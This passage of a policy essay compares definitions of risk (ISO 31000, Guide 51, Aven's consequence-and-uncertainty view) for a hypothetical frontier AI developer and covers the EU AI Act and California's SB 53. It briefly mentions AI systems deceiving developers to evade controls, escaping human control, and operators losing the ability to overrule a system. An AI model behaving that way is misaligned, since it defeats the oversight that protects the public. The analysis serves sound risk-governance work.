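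Even when objectives exist, they may be a poor guide. Aven and Aven (2011), in *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, worry that companies will concentrate on meeting "more or less arbitrary objectives" instead of looking for the best overall solution. A target is often a round number that a board chose for convenience or to motivate staff. If risk is defined by its effect on objectives, moving the target changes the risk even when nothing else has changed.

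Suppose the developer's objective is that nobody dies because of the model's medical advice. It is almost certain to miss this objective every year. If the board changes the objective to fewer than 20 deaths a year, the chance of missing it falls to about 1 in 290. The risk almost disappears when defined by its effect on objectives, but it is unchanged under the harm-based definition, because the model gives the same answers and the same number of people die.

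Aven and Aven propose describing consequences on scales of impact or severity, together with the uncertainty about them, and use a large oil company as an example. On such a scale, 10 deaths count the same whatever the target. This deals with arbitrary targets, but the analyst still has to decide which consequences, and whose losses, to include. Aven and Aven were thinking about how a company creates value, and a company could draw up a severity scale entirely in dollars. The advantage of listing consequences instead of objectives is that leaving out a million deaths is a visible omission, whereas a company that leaves them out of its objectives may only be describing its business.

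The Society for Risk Analysis offers a way to reconcile the two sides by treating ISO's definition as a special case of the Society's own. *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk* (Aven, 2023) likewise describes recent frameworks that include most existing definitions as special cases.

This shows that the definitions are compatible, but it is a weak defence of ISO's. As a special case, ISO's definition leaves out every consequence that doesn't affect the stated objectives. Little of importance is lost when an oil company asks whether a new pipeline will pay for itself, but the AI developer's assessment could leave out the harm to most of the victims.

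### A pandemic as lost revenue

If risk is defined by its effect on objectives, and a developer's only objectives are revenue and market share, then a pandemic counts as a risk only to the extent that it affects the company's business.

To see how much it would count, suppose that each death from bad medical advice costs the developer $5 million in lost sales, because patients and doctors hear about it and stop using the model. Suppose also that a pandemic would put the company out of business, and that all its future revenue is worth $50 billion today. With the middle expert's probability of 1 in 100,000, multiplying losses by probabilities gives:

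- harm A: 10 × $5 million = $50 million a year
- harm B: 1/100,000 × $50 billion = $500,000 a year

The two harms have the same expected number of deaths, but bad medical advice is 100 times as important as the pandemic when they are measured by their effect on the developer's objectives. The developer would not give up more than $500,000 of revenue a year to remove the danger of a pandemic. If the highest of the three expert estimates, 1 in 1,000, is right, the pandemic's expected cost to the company is $50 million a year. The two harms would then be equally important to the developer, although the pandemic would cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year and bad medical advice would cause 10.

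The pandemic counts for so little because a company can't lose more than everything it has. This company loses $50 billion whether 1 million people die or 100 million do, which is $50,000 per death in the smaller pandemic and $500 in the larger one. Courts could order it to compensate the victims' families, but a bankrupt company can't pay. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm falls entirely on other people, so the gap between the company's risk and the public's is widest for catastrophes.

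The company's expected loss would fall to $50,000 a year if investigators had only a 1 in 10 chance of tracing the pandemic to the model. A pandemic that nobody traced to the model might raise sales, if people stayed at home and used it more. The definition covers positive effects, so the company would have to record the possible increase as an opportunity.

Some ways of reducing the developer's risk would not make anyone else safer. ISO's 2009 list of treatments includes sharing the risk with other parties through contracts and financing. The developer could buy insurance against lost revenue, or sign contracts that pass the liability to its customers. A pandemic would then have less effect on the developer's objectives but would kill just as many people.

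Even a conscientious risk manager who followed the definition and accepted the two objectives would arrive at the same figures.

### Adding public safety to the objectives

ISO's defenders can answer that the developer has written its objectives badly. An organisation can include public safety among its objectives, and the health and safety goals in the 2009 notes show that the committee expected some organisations to do so. The principles in the same edition list human health and safety first among the areas where risk management should improve performance.

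Suppose the developer adds a third objective, to cause no mass deaths, defined as more than 1,000 deaths in a year. The pandemic is then a risk in itself, even if nobody traces it to the model, and insuring the company's revenue no longer reduces that risk. The experts' disagreement, which made little difference to the company's finances, becomes a reason to find out more before the release.

What counts as a risk still depends heavily on how the objective is worded. The objective is missed whether a pandemic kills 1 million people or 1 billion, and nothing in it makes the second outcome worse. Harm A still does not count as a risk, because 10 deaths a year is far below the limit. The word "cause" is also open to dispute. If the model supplied one missing step to people who already knew the rest, the developer could say that those people caused the pandemic.

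The developer also has to decide how much the new safety objective matters compared with the old ones. A safeguard might reduce the chance of mass deaths from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million and cost 2% of revenue. Under the ISO 31000 definition, both are effects on objectives, one good and one bad, but the definition provides no way to weigh them. ISO 31000 allows the developer to treat the safety objective as a limit that no amount of revenue can override, or to trade it off against the other two objectives.

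Defining risk by its effect on objectives allows good safety work but doesn't require it. A company could make it an objective to keep the probability and severity of harm to other people as low as possible. The definition would then give much the same results as the harm-based one, because the objective would contain the harm-based definition. But a company that left the public out of its objectives would also be applying the definition correctly.

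Purdy's defence, that standardising requires compromise, is partly persuasive here, because a guide for banks, charities and mines can't prescribe each organisation's objectives. Leaving that choice to the organisation makes ISO 31000 flexible as a management tool, but it is a weakness in a standard that a government might rely on to protect people from a company.

### Whose objectives count

Under ISO 31000, the organisation decides whether to add the third objective. ISO wrote the guidelines for people who "create and protect value in organizations". According to the 2009 edition, the limits against which an organisation judges its risks, called risk criteria, are based on its own objectives and circumstances.

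The standard's definition of a stakeholder includes the people who might die. It covers anyone who can affect a decision, can be affected by it, or believes that it affects them. For a model that could help to cause a pandemic, that could be everyone alive. Under the 2009 edition, organisations should involve stakeholders and consider their views when setting risk criteria. But the edition describes consultation as working through "influence rather than power", and as an input to a decision rather than a share in making it. The developer could therefore consult the public, hear that most people want a firm limit on catastrophic risk, and release the model without one.

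The board could also drop the objective "cause no mass deaths" later, perhaps because a rival released a similar model or investors complained about the cost of the safeguards. If it did, the pandemic would again count as a $500,000 problem under this definition.

A government can reduce this freedom by law, since ISO accepts that risk criteria can come from laws. The effect depends on how the company translates the law into an objective. The million deaths count if the objective is to prevent mass deaths, but if it is to avoid penalties, they count only as a fine, which has the same ceiling as any other loss to the company. This is one reason the European Union has objected to using organisation-centred standards for its AI Act.

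ISO's risk management committee has started to distinguish between these kinds of risk. In February 2026 it registered ISO 31011, a project that will give guidance on handling risks and opportunities within management systems. In the project's scope, ISO (2026) separates risks that organisations face from risks that they cause, and both from risks that society faces. For the invented developer, lost revenue belongs to the first group and the pandemic to the other two. The committee also has a working group on societal risk management. But ISO 31011 is at an early stage and will contain no requirements.

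### Standards and risk science

Hillson hoped in 2009 that ISO would change the definition in the near future, and Leitch and Aven published their criticisms over the next two years. ISO nevertheless kept the five-word definition when it revised the standard in 2018. The main changes it listed concerned the principles, leadership by top management, repeated review and a shorter text.

Aven and Ylönen (2019), in *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, see this as part of a larger problem. Standards such as ISO 31000 are increasingly influential despite strong criticism of their quality, and Aven and Ylönen conclude that reliance on them is a "serious threat" to progress in the study of risk and safety. They want broader and more scientific forums to guide practice. A standard is harder to correct than a journal article, which a researcher can dispute by publishing another.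 Someone has to persuade a committee to change the standard, and in the meantime companies continue to train their staff in the old version.

It is hard to establish how much harm this does. Ingvarson and Hassel (2023), in *On the strength of arguments related to standardization in risk management regulations*, searched the scientific literature for the effects of standardising risk management in regulation. They found little empirical evidence for the arguments on either side, and judged many of the arguments weak or even contradictory. ISO 31000 hasn't stopped scientists from developing other definitions, since the Society for Risk Analysis published its own glossary. Aven (2023) reports that practitioners use a wide range of definitions, many of them based on conventions from several decades ago. Many of those conventions must be older than ISO 31000, so the standard can't be the only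 reason practice has fallen behind the science.

There is better evidence about who takes part in the committee's work. Ingvarson (2025), in *Who influences standardisation processes?*, reports on more than three years as a participant in several standards groups, including the task group that considered whether ISO 31000 needed revising. Ingvarson counted every contribution in 38 of that group's meetings, except greetings and contributions by the chair, the secretary and guests. The group had 49 active members from 15 countries, and 24 of the members came from Canada and the United States. The five most active members made 46% of the 1,784 contributions, and the top ten made 72%. Fluent English speakers were about three-quarters of the members and made 91% of the contributions.

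A handful of people did most of the talking about a standard that organisations around the world use, but Ingvarson warns that being active in meetings need not lead to particular wording in a standard. The task group was also considering whether a revision was needed, not drafting a definition. Ingvarson, like Aven and Ylönen, sees a shortage of risk scientists in this work, but couldn't count them without confirmed information about the members' employers. Scientists can contribute through the Society for Risk Analysis, which has formal liaison status on ISO's committee. The European risk managers' federation and international bodies for accountants and internal auditors have the same status, and their members are more likely to work for companies than to study disasters.

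### The revision of ISO 31000

The current revision of ISO 31000 gives critics another chance to change it. New Zealand Security Magazine's *ISO 31000:2018 must be reformed! Risk and resilience experts make the case* (2023) summarises a white paper from that year in which Carl Gibson, Jason Brown and Elizabeth Gibson argue for a thorough revision. They accept that the standard has been a great success, but say it ignores much of the good research on uncertainty and risk. They also think its untested claim to suit every field has led people to use it for purposes where it is "wholly unsuitable". Under its influence, they write, risk management has increasingly become a matter of filling in lists of risks. Such a list could easily include the pandemic and rate it "unlikely".

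ISO began the project in October 2024 and on 7 January 2026 sent the committee draft to the national standards bodies for comment and a vote. In June, three months after the consultation closed, ISO's project page still listed no later stage. A draft international standard, a vote on it and final approval would normally follow, so there is still time for the wording to change.

ISO hasn't published the committee draft, and I found no public indication of whether the definition of risk will change. The project's entry repeats the scope of the 2018 edition word for word, including the phrase "faced by organizations", but this may only be a placeholder. For a developer of frontier AI, a change to that phrase could matter more than a change to the definition. If the new edition also covered the risks that organisations cause, a company following it could no longer count a pandemic it caused only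 as lost revenue.

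## What does a harm-based definition count, and what does it miss?

The harm-based definition combines the probability of harm with its severity, whoever suffers it. If a pandemic might kill a million people, the definition counts all of those deaths, whether or not anyone traces the virus to the developer. It doesn't count the developer's lost revenue.

The harm-based definition comes with a method that engineers have long used on ordinary products. That method is harder to apply to frontier AI, partly because some of the outcomes people fear are hard to describe as an injury to anyone.

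### From hazard to harm

ISO/IEC Guide 51 breaks an accident into stages: a hazard, a hazardous situation in which people, property or the environment are exposed to it, and a hazardous event that causes harm unless someone avoids or limits the harm.

For harm B, the pandemic, the hazard is the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. The public comes within reach of it once somebody who wants to start a pandemic can use that knowledge. The event is the release of a virus, and the harm is a million deaths. The middle expert might have arrived at 1 in 100,000 a year by estimating three probabilities:

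- 1 in 10 that such a person gets detailed help from the model
- 1 in 100 that this person then makes and releases a working virus
- 1 in 100 that nobody contains the outbreak

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The probability of each step has to be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Someone clever enough to get round the model's refusals is probably also better than most would-be attackers at laboratory work, so an estimate based on the average attacker would understate the chance that the laboratory step succeeds. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

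Splitting up the estimate shows what each safeguard would achieve. If better refusals cut the first probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the chance of a pandemic falls to 1 in 1 million a year. Vaccine research would lower the third probability instead. The chain also shows why a high score on a virology test is not itself a risk. Touzet and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk and treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output. A model available only to a dozen vetted scientists may score as high on the test as a public one, but far fewer people could misuse it.

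Guide 51 also gives an order for reducing risk. Designers should first try to make the product itself safe, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. For harm A, the bad medical advice, a warning to check doses with a pharmacist might save some lives. A warning would do nothing to prevent harm B, because the person reading it is the attacker.

### Combining probability with severity

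The harm-based definition does not specify how to combine a harm's probability with its severity. If the developer multiplies them, harms A and B still tie. If it uses a grid of categories instead, harm A might be "almost certain, limited" and harm B "very unlikely, catastrophic", and whoever drew up the grid has to decide which is worse.

A third approach is to set a maximum probability for each level of severity. Suppose the developer decides that no harm that could kill more than 1,000 people at once may have a probability above 1 in 1 million a year. Harm B, at 1 in 100,000, is ten times over the limit, and the better refusals would bring it just within the limit. Harm A is not subject to this limit. All three approaches apply the harm-based definition correctly, so the objections to expected loss apply to only one way of using it.

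Someone also has to decide when the risk is low enough. Guide 51 bases this decision on the current values of society, while ISO 31000 bases it on the organisation's own objectives. Using society's values is better for outsiders, but it is much easier to do for a kettle than for a frontier model. People have used kettles for generations, and their complaints and purchases show roughly what risks they accept. They have no such experience with a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and the people exposed to that risk live in many societies with different values.

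### Why the European Union chose it

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act adopts the harm-based definition in almost the same words as Guide 51. Evas (2024) explained the choice in a presentation for the European Commission, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*. The Act belongs to the New Legislative Framework, a family of 26 EU laws covering products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. These laws share their main definitions and procedures and are meant to keep unsafe products off the market. Evas contrasted their definition of risk with the one based on the effect of uncertainty, under which a deviation from the expected can be positive.

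Using the same definition throughout has a practical benefit. A company that puts AI into a medical device may have to follow both the AI Act and the medical device rules, and the AI Act lets it combine the two risk management procedures. Combining them would be much harder if "risk" meant possible injury to patients in one law and any surprise to the company in the other.

The Act covers fundamental rights as well as traditional product safety. A hiring system that wrongly rejects women can cause harm that the Act recognises, even though it doesn't injure anyone or damage any property.

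For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, Article 9 sets out a process much like Guide 51's. The provider identifies risks, estimates and evaluates them, and reduces them first through design, then through protective measures, and finally through information and training. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set in advance, so it can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results. But it only has to identify risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable. That limit is fair to companies, which can't search for dangers nobody could imagine, but the most surprising failures may fall outside the assessment.

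### Risks to organisations and risks to people

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* soon after the Act became law. It says that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that there are "fundamental differences" between managing risks to those objectives and dealing with risks to individuals.

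With the hiring system, the employer faces risks such as a lawsuit, bad publicity and the loss of good candidates, while the rejected applicant risks losing a job she should have had. These risks overlap when she finds out and sues, but in many cases she will never know why she was turned down. An employer that wanted only to protect itself could spend its money on lawyers instead of correcting the system.

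The JRC's argument applies especially to two standards from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and builds on ISO 31000, while ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. In the second half of Evas's presentation, Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC listed where the two standards depart from the Act. Their objectives and terms, including the definition of risk, differ from the Act's, and they focus more on organisations than on products. They also offer a lot of guidance but few requirements, and do not cover some of the Act's technical requirements.

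According to the European Commission, the law presumes that a product meets the matching legal requirements if it complies with a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. ISO/IEC 23894 can't give a company this protection in its present form because it contains only guidance. The Commission also considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

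A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, is responsible for the new standards. In 2024 the committee declined to develop two key standards for the Act together with ISO and the IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Early in 2026, however, national bodies were considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), nobody intends it to be a harmonised standard under the Act. A company that follows it would still have to show separately that its products comply.

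### The European draft standard

The committee's own risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. The draft text in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* takes its definition of risk from Guide 51. Its scope clause excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", which is the purpose of ISO 31000.

The drafters changed Guide 51's definition of harm, though. They added interference with fundamental rights, and they now count damage to property and the environment only when it can injure people's health or interfere with their rights. If an AI system wrecked an empty warehouse, the loss of the building would be a harm under Guide 51 but might not be one under the draft.

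Interference with a right doesn't have to leave anyone worse off. In the draft's example, reading another person's private information without consent interferes with their right to privacy even if nothing else happens. This helps to explain why the draft doesn't require a numerical measure of severity. A loss of privacy has no natural unit that an analyst could multiply by a probability, as they can with a number of deaths.

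The draft requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. It defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, as Guide 51 does, and describes consulting affected people, or groups representing them, as a useful way to set the criteria. So the provider can no longer leave the public out of its assessment, but it still has a large part in deciding how much danger the public should accept. The provider must also take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft explains as currently accepted good practice, but this may not be adequate in an industry as young as frontier AI.

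The draft has moved slowly. The drafters finished it and sent it to the Commission in December 2025. The enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote, opened in May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a public comment period in Germany from 11 September to 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards that pass the enquiry and leave any comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary.

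A positive result isn't certain. The companion standard on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support at its enquiry in January 2026. It still came out in October, and was then the only requested standard to have been published, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the standards were late.

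Even when finished, prEN 18228 will not directly govern the release of a frontier model. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and it relies on a voluntary code of practice for them. The standard could apply to a company that builds a diagnostic tool on the invented developer's model. That company would have to consider harm A, but it would have little reason to consider harm B, because someone trying to start a pandemic would not need a diagnostic tool.

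### Why two groups working on frontier AI prefer it

Frontier developers can still choose the harm-based definition, which two groups of researchers have recommended or adopted for work on the most capable models. Touzet and colleagues prefer it partly because advanced AI endangers society at large, not only the developer. They also point out that many international standards on the dangers products pose to users and other people are based on Guide 51, and that many experts disagree with counting good outcomes as risk. The definition also suits their method, which traces each path from a hazard to a harm and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity.

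Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 to protect life, so they leave out two treatments that ISO 31000 allows. These are transferring a risk to someone else and knowingly accepting it, neither of which reduces harm. This would usefully prevent the hypothetical developer from counting an insurance policy, or a contract that makes its customers liable, as a safety measure.

These are good reasons, but they rest on the purpose of each definition, not on evidence that companies using one cause fewer accidents. The groups are also not fully independent, since Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI co-wrote both papers.

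Ziosi and colleagues also describe why safety engineering is difficult to apply to frontier models. An assessment usually starts from the product's intended use and then considers foreseeable misuse. A toaster has one intended use, but people use a general-purpose model for medical questions, programming, homework and many other tasks, and its capabilities depend on the instructions and tools they give it. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. If nobody thinks of a scenario, nobody can estimate its probability or severity, so the assessment leaves it out.

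### Laws that set a minimum severity

Unlike the AI Act, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly by a fixed amount of harm. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if it comes from expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks or certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

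New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to be closer to California's law, so the figure of 100 may not match the current law.

A fixed severity threshold has a clear advantage over ISO 31000's definition because a company can't remove the public from the assessment by rewriting its objectives. The hypothetical pandemic would kill 20,000 times as many people as California's threshold requires. A developer whose model gave expert-level help in making the virus would have to treat the pandemic as a possible catastrophe, even if its board cared only about revenue.

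But the threshold sets only how severe the harm must be, not how likely. SB 53 applies to risks that are "foreseeable and material" but gives no number for either word. The developer could cite its own expert's estimate of 1 in 10 million and argue that this is too small to be material. A regulator could cite another of the developer's experts, who estimated 1 in 1,000, and reply that this is certainly large enough. Above the threshold, the law also doesn't distinguish between an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills everybody.

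Harm A is outside SB 53's definition both because bad medical advice is not among the listed causes and because the deaths don't come from a single incident. Even if the model became so popular that its mistakes killed 10,000 people a year, the law would not class them as a catastrophic risk. Such deaths are still serious, but excluding them is defensible if product liability and medical regulation deal with them, leaving a special law to concentrate on disasters that would overwhelm the courts and bankrupt the company.

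### Dangers that come before any injury

A harm-based assessment needs a probability, and the developer's three experts still disagree about it. The lowest estimate is within the limit of 1 in 1 million a year, the middle one exceeds it by a factor of 10, and the highest exceeds it by a factor of 1,000. The definition doesn't help the developer choose between them, or require the developer to note that all three are little better than guesses.

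Some of the most serious worries about AI are also about events in which nobody is hurt at first. For example, the operators of an AI system that runs a city's water supply might discover that they can no longer overrule it. If the water is still clean, nobody is ill and nothing is broken, then no harm has occurred by Guide 51's definition.

A harm-based definition doesn't exclude loss of control, because it covers harm that may happen later. Losing control of the water supply makes future harm more likely, so a safety engineer would include it in the assessment as a hazardous situation. But the engineer also has to say what the system might do next, how many people would suffer and how likely that is. If the operators no longer understand or control the system, there may be no basis for any of those estimates. An assessor who can't fill in a severity and a probability may then leave the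 event out.

SB 53 partly avoids this by naming some warning signs directly. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one has been hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Concentration of power is harder to fit into a harm-based definition. Suppose a small group uses AI to run a country's police, courts and tax offices, so that it no longer needs the cooperation of officials or citizens, and then cancels elections. If the group governs mildly, a Guide 51 assessment may never have an injury to record. The European definition covers this case better, because losing the vote interferes with a fundamental right, and the AI Act's stated purpose includes protecting democracy and the rule of law. But it might still miss a company that became so important to the economy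 that no government dared to regulate it. People would have lost something valuable, but it would be hard to point to one person whose rights the company had violated.

### Harms that accumulate

Most discussion of existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, concerns a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that a catastrophe could also build up from many smaller disruptions. Society might survive manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance or job losses individually, but together they could worsen one another and wear down institutions, markets and public trust until a fairly modest shock caused an irreversible collapse.

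A single-incident rule handles this badly. Suppose ten AI-assisted cyberattacks in a year each cause $200 million in damage. Together they cause $2 billion, twice California's threshold for property damage, but each attack reaches only a fifth of the threshold. Adding up the damage would solve this example, but it would not fully address Kasirzadeh's argument, in which the early disruptions also change the probability and severity of the later ones. A country can cope with a banking failure when people trust the government and the power stays on. The same failure could be disastrous after a year of blackouts and forged news reports.

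The final shock might not involve AI. If a drought or an ordinary financial crisis brought down a society that AI had weakened, an investigator looking for a single incident involving a frontier model would not find one.

Kasirzadeh presents the accumulative account as a hypothesis and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Societies repair themselves between shocks, and sometimes learn from them, so small disruptions don't have to add up to a collapse. But the possibility that they could shows a gap in a law that applies to one incident at a time.

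The harm-based definition itself contains no such restriction. An analyst could treat the gradual weakening of society as one long scenario with its own probability and severity. Product safety assessments are poorly suited to this because each provider examines its own product. prEN 18228 has a separate step for evaluating the overall risk that remains after safeguards, but it covers only one AI system at a time. If a hundred companies each release a system that slightly damages public trust, each could correctly report a small risk, and none of their assessments would include the combined effect.

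### The lives the model saves

For the invented developer, the harm-based definition counts harms A and B but not the 50 people a year the model is expected to save. The risk would be the same whether the model saved 5,000 people or none.

Counting deaths separately from rescues prevents the developer from using 50 rescues to offset 10 deaths. It can also make a bad decision look like a safety improvement. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse every medical question. Deaths from bad advice fall from 10 a year to zero, and the assessment shows that harm A has disappeared. But the 50 people a year whom the model would have saved now die of undiagnosed illnesses. Total deaths rise by 40 a year, yet none of the 50 counts as a harm that the model caused.

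## What happens when nobody can estimate the probabilities?

The developer's three experts disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the probability of harm B, the pandemic. Terje Aven's consequence-and-uncertainty definition lets an analyst report a serious risk without pretending to have measured it, but the developer still has to decide how to respond.

### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, the causal model linking actions to those outcomes, or the probabilities. Disagreement about any one of these makes the uncertainty deep. By contrast, an insurer that starts covering houses in a new town doesn't know how often they burn, but it knows what a fire is and what causes one, and it can estimate the probability after a few years of claims.

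Harm B is much harder to estimate. The experts agree on the outcome only because the example fixes it at 1 million deaths. The expert who estimates 1 in 10 million may think that nearly every would-be attacker would fail at the laboratory work, however good the instructions. The one who estimates 1 in 1,000 may think that good instructions are what attackers have always lacked. The two experts are using different causal models, and no past cases show which is right.

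As Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues explain in *Dark Speculation* (2025), the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people know the possible events but not their probabilities. Frontier AI also involves what later economists called radical uncertainty, in which nobody has thought of some of the events. Drug regulators rarely face radical uncertainty. They may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it does to patients.

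### Consequences, uncertainty and knowledge

Under the consequence-and-uncertainty definition, risk is the consequences of an activity together with the associated uncertainties. Logan and colleagues write this as:

Risk = (C, U)

C stands for the consequences and U for the uncertainties about them. The brackets mean that risk has both parts, not that C is multiplied by U. The consequences can be good or bad, but they have to affect something people value, and the Society for Risk Analysis adds that at least one possible outcome is always undesirable. By this definition, the developer faces a risk if releasing the model could cause a pandemic and nobody knows whether it will, even if the developer never asked the experts for an estimate.

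To express how large a risk is, an analyst writes a description with three parts, (C′, Q, K):

- C′ is the consequences the analyst has specified.
- Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them, usually a probability.
- K is the knowledge behind C′ and Q, including a judgement of how strong it is.

C is whatever actually happens, while C′ is what the analyst thought of and wrote down. If the developer considered only medical advice and pandemics, and the model helps someone shut down a continent's power grid, the blackout belongs to C but not to C′. Logan and colleagues also want the analyst to state how long the activity lasts and how long after an event its consequences still count.

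For harm B, C′ might be 1 million deaths within five years of an outbreak that starts while the model is in use. Q is a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 a year. K consists of three expert opinions and the experts' assumptions about attackers, laboratories and hospitals, with no past cases.

### Weak, moderate and strong knowledge

In 2009 Roger Flage and Aven proposed a scheme for grading K, the strength of knowledge. Knowledge is strong only if it meets all of these conditions that are relevant:

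- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- There is plenty of reliable data.
- Experts broadly agree.
- People understand the phenomena well, and their models predict accurately.

A single serious flaw makes the knowledge behind a risk assessment weak. The assumptions may be drastic simplifications, the data may be missing or unreliable, the experts may disagree, or nobody may understand the phenomena well enough to model them. Knowledge between weak and strong is moderate.

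Knowledge about harm B is weak, because there are no data and the experts disagree. The developer can count the deaths from harm A, the bad medical advice, so knowledge about it could be strong within a few years. With the middle expert's estimate, both harms have an expected loss of 10 deaths a year, but they differ in K. Distinguishing them this way doesn't require treating a death in a disaster as worse than a death on its own.

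A good analysis can still get a weak grade. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that a sound assessment with little data can be better than one with reliable data and hidden assumptions. A more practical drawback for frontier AI is that nearly every catastrophic failure would be graded "weak". The grade can therefore distinguish the pandemic from bad medical advice, but not from a cyberattack on the power grid.

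### Three kinds of surprise

Aven also classifies extreme surprises by who could have foreseen them. Some are unknown to everyone. For example, a model might cause mass harm by a route that no scientist has imagined. Consulting experts would not reveal that route, so the developer can prepare only in general ways, such as by keeping the ability to withdraw the model quickly.

Other events are unknown to the analysts but known to somebody else. A virologist at another institute may know a technique that makes the pandemic much easier to start, while the developer's team has never heard of it. This kind of surprise is often the easiest to prevent, because the developer can ask outsiders to review its list.

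Finally, analysts may know about an event and judge its probability negligible. Suppose the developer's team consults only the expert who estimates 1 in 10 million for the pandemic. The expected loss is 0.1 deaths a year, a hundredth of the figure for bad medical advice, so the team stops considering the pandemic. A strength-of-knowledge grade would help most here, because "negligible, weak knowledge" would give the team a reason to check the estimate. It would show that the estimate comes from one person, unlike a probability of 1 in 10 million for a plane crash on a given flight, which comes from a long record of flights.

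### Averaging the three experts

Most decision makers would want a single figure from the three experts, and there are two common ways of averaging them. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by three:

(1/10,000,000 + 1/100,000 + 1/1,000) ÷ 3 ≈ 1/2,970

With 1 million deaths, that is an expected loss of about 337 deaths a year. The geometric mean multiplies the probabilities and takes the cube root:

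∛(1/10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000) = 1/100,000

That is 10 deaths a year. So the pandemic is either 34 times as bad as harm A or equally bad, depending on a choice that most readers of the assessment would not notice.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be the one. The chance of a pandemic is then 1 in 2,970, though the highest estimate supplies 99% of that figure. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three estimates are rough readings of the same evidence, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But if even one expert considers the pandemic impossible, the geometric mean is zero.

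The table shows what the developer would report about harm B under each definition. The revenue figures assume, as before, that a pandemic would destroy a company worth $50 billion.

| Definition | Report on harm B | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 337 or 10 deaths a year | The disagreement, and why the analyst chose one average |
| Objectives-based | $16.8 million or $500,000 of lost revenue a year | The deaths, unless preventing them is an objective |
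| Harm-based | 1 million deaths, with a probability of 1 in 2,970 or 1 in 100,000 a year | How far apart the experts are, and how little evidence they have |
| Consequence-and-uncertainty | 1 million deaths, with a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 a year; weak knowledge | A ranking against harm A, and any event nobody specified |

Under the consequence-and-uncertainty definition, a risk description is incomplete without the range and the reasons for it. The first three definitions don't require them, though good analysts who use those definitions often publish them anyway.

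### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in. They can reply that K is unnecessary because Q already covers everything. Someone who doesn't know which expert to trust can weight each expert's estimate and combine them into one probability, which includes the doubt about the experts. That probability is enough for deciding whether to take a single bet.

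Bayesians can also represent weak knowledge. Suppose one coin has landed heads in exactly half of 10,000 tosses, and a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. A Bayesian who treats every possible bias of the second coin as equally likely would give both coins a 50% chance of heads. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the first stays at about 50%, while the estimate for the second rises to about 92%. When knowledge is weak, new evidence would easily change the probability, so it is worth gathering more evidence before deciding.

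This is a strong reply, and it shows that K needn't be a mysterious extra component. But for harm B, the expected number of deaths depends almost entirely on the weight given to the highest estimate. Each percentage point of weight adds about 10 expected deaths a year. Giving that estimate a third of the weight produces 337, while giving it 1% and splitting the rest equally between the other two experts produces about 15. Nobody has evidence that would favour one weight over the other, and a board that sees only the final number can't tell how much it depends on that choice. A Bayesian also faces Kaplan and Garrick's problem of choosing a probability for the scenarios nobody has thought of.

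A better objection to K is that a label such as "weak knowledge" doesn't tell anyone what to do. Given that label, one board could release the model because nobody has good evidence that it is dangerous, while another could hold it back because nobody has good evidence that it is safe. Both would be applying the consequence-and-uncertainty definition correctly, so they also need a rule for making the decision.

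### Rules for deciding

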